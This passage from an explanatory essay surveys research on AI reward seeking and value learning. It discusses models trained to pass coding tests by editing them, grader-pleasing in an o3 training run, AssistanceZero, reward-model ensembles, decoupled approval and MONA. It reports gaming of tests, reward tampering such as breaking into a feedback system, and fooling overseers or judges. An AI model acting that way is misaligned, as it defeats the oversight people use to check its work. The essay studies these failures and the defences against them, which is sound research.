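The last four rows are for open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. The invented documents mentioned none of those exploits, so learning to cheat seems to have given the models a broader tendency to please graders. In the o3 run, the grader's influence on coding style also grew on average across 14 tests, though the growth was clear in only some of them. The balance of influence among other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

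The condition that produced the 9 per cent figure comes close to Turner's test. Company leaders wanted the task finished, the grader wanted honesty, and the late snapshot usually gave up the task. It falls short of the test because the documents made honesty more prominent in both conditions, and because Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. The model also didn't interfere with its grader. It behaved as Dewey's reinforcement learner does while serving people is still the best way to get reward, and the experiment didn't test what it would do if it could take over the reward signal.

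All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and most of it from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after training on verifiable rewards. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean the documents were badly tuned, since they needed many attempts to get their own to work. Even so, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seekers.

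AI models may be cheating less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December on findings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These findings have less bearing on the models' motives. If developers penalise cheating, a model that wants approval will also cheat less, at least where it expects someone to check.

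### An assistant that keeps track of many goals

Some researchers have tried to directly build the kind of agent the theory describes. In the largest attempt, AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to play an assistance game. The human wants to build a particular house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant must infer the design from the human's actions. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

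A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, its guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it would give the assistant an incentive to stop the human from building and place the blocks itself.

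AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One network takes the history of the game as input and outputs a probability for each type of block at each location, a prediction of the human's next action, a suggested action for the assistant, and an estimate of future reward. A search procedure uses these outputs to simulate possible continuations of the game. The block probabilities act as a posterior over goals. Because the network can also process simulated histories, the search can account for what the assistant would learn.

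In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house, and the human needed 179 building actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and an expert human helper's at 4.0. When the first assistant made a wall too high and the participant broke one block of the extra row, the assistant often removed the rest.

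This assistant comes closer to Dewey's value learner than anything else trained at such a scale. It has a distribution over goals, and it can't alter the actual goal, which is a house design fixed before play begins. But the experimenters knew every design and used it to compute the reward during training, which nobody can do for human values in general. They also had to supply the likelihood, a model of how people act given a goal. They compared eight such models, and the ones that assumed nearly optimal building predicted real people badly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five recorded players. The assistant can't forge human actions in the game, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would tamper with its evidence.

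The assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and had it act on the network's first output. The trained system can therefore work without calculating expected utility. A proof about agents that do calculate it applies to such a system only as far as the system's behavior matches what the calculation would produce.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline an untested plan for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would benefit from asking questions but not from fooling the simulated user. It could still benefit from fooling the judge, so the plan reintroduces the kind of grader that o3's late snapshot tried to satisfy.

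### Reward models that disagree

An easier step is to train several reward models on the same human judgements and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. For example, five models might score an ordinary answer 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4, and a strange one 9, 9, 9, 1 and 2. The strange answer has the higher average, 6 against 5. If training uses the lowest score instead, the ordinary answer ranks higher, 4 against 1.

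Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that this cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation, the point in training where the reward model's scores keep rising while true quality falls. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors. If all five models overrate long answers, even the lowest score for a padded answer will be too high.

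The group of reward models corresponds to a small pool of utility functions, but the chatbot can't use it as a value learner would. Whether developers take the average or the minimum, they still train the chatbot on one number per answer. In the usual set-up, nothing the user says during a conversation changes the weight of each reward model, so the chatbot has no reason to ask which model is right when they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this case, in which an agent that can't learn more about its goal acts as if the average were the goal. Taking the minimum makes the chatbot more cautious, which helps against gaming, but still gives it no reason to accept correction.

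### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the action the supervisor rated.

Suppose the diamond-pusher can either push diamonds, which deserves a rating of 1, or break into the feedback system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating received in that step. It currently chooses each action half the time.

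| Action | Deserved rating | Rating when it is also the action taken | Average rating when decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push diamonds | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Break in | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, breaking in looks better by 9 points. With decoupling, break-ins inflate both ratings equally, so pushing diamonds keeps its lead of 1. In symbols, let a be the action taken, b the action rated, A(b) the deserved rating and c(a) the distortion. The average update is

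E[(A(b) + c(a)) ∇ log π(b)] = E[A(b) ∇ log π(b)]

The distortion drops out because a and b are independent and ∇ log π(b) averages to zero. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where feedback passed through objects that the agent could push. Ordinary learners tampered with the objects, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

This gives training something like the unriggable property, because the agent's choice of action doesn't shift the average direction of learning. The protection holds only if the distortion doesn't depend on which action the system is asked to rate. If a break-in makes the system report 10 for "break in" and 0 for everything else, the average ratings become 5 for breaking in and 0.5 for pushing diamonds, and the agent again has an incentive to break in. The supervisor must also judge an action's long-term worth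 without waiting for its results. Because there is no distribution over goals, the agent also has no reason to seek better evidence.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related method in 2025 called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). It trains each step of a task separately, using an overseer's judgement of how promising the step is instead of later rewards. If a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, ordinary training favours weak tests because they make the second step easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on the overseer's judgement of them, so the model gains nothing by preparing an exploit one step ahead. The model can still gain by fooling the overseer within a single step, and it may never learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to see.
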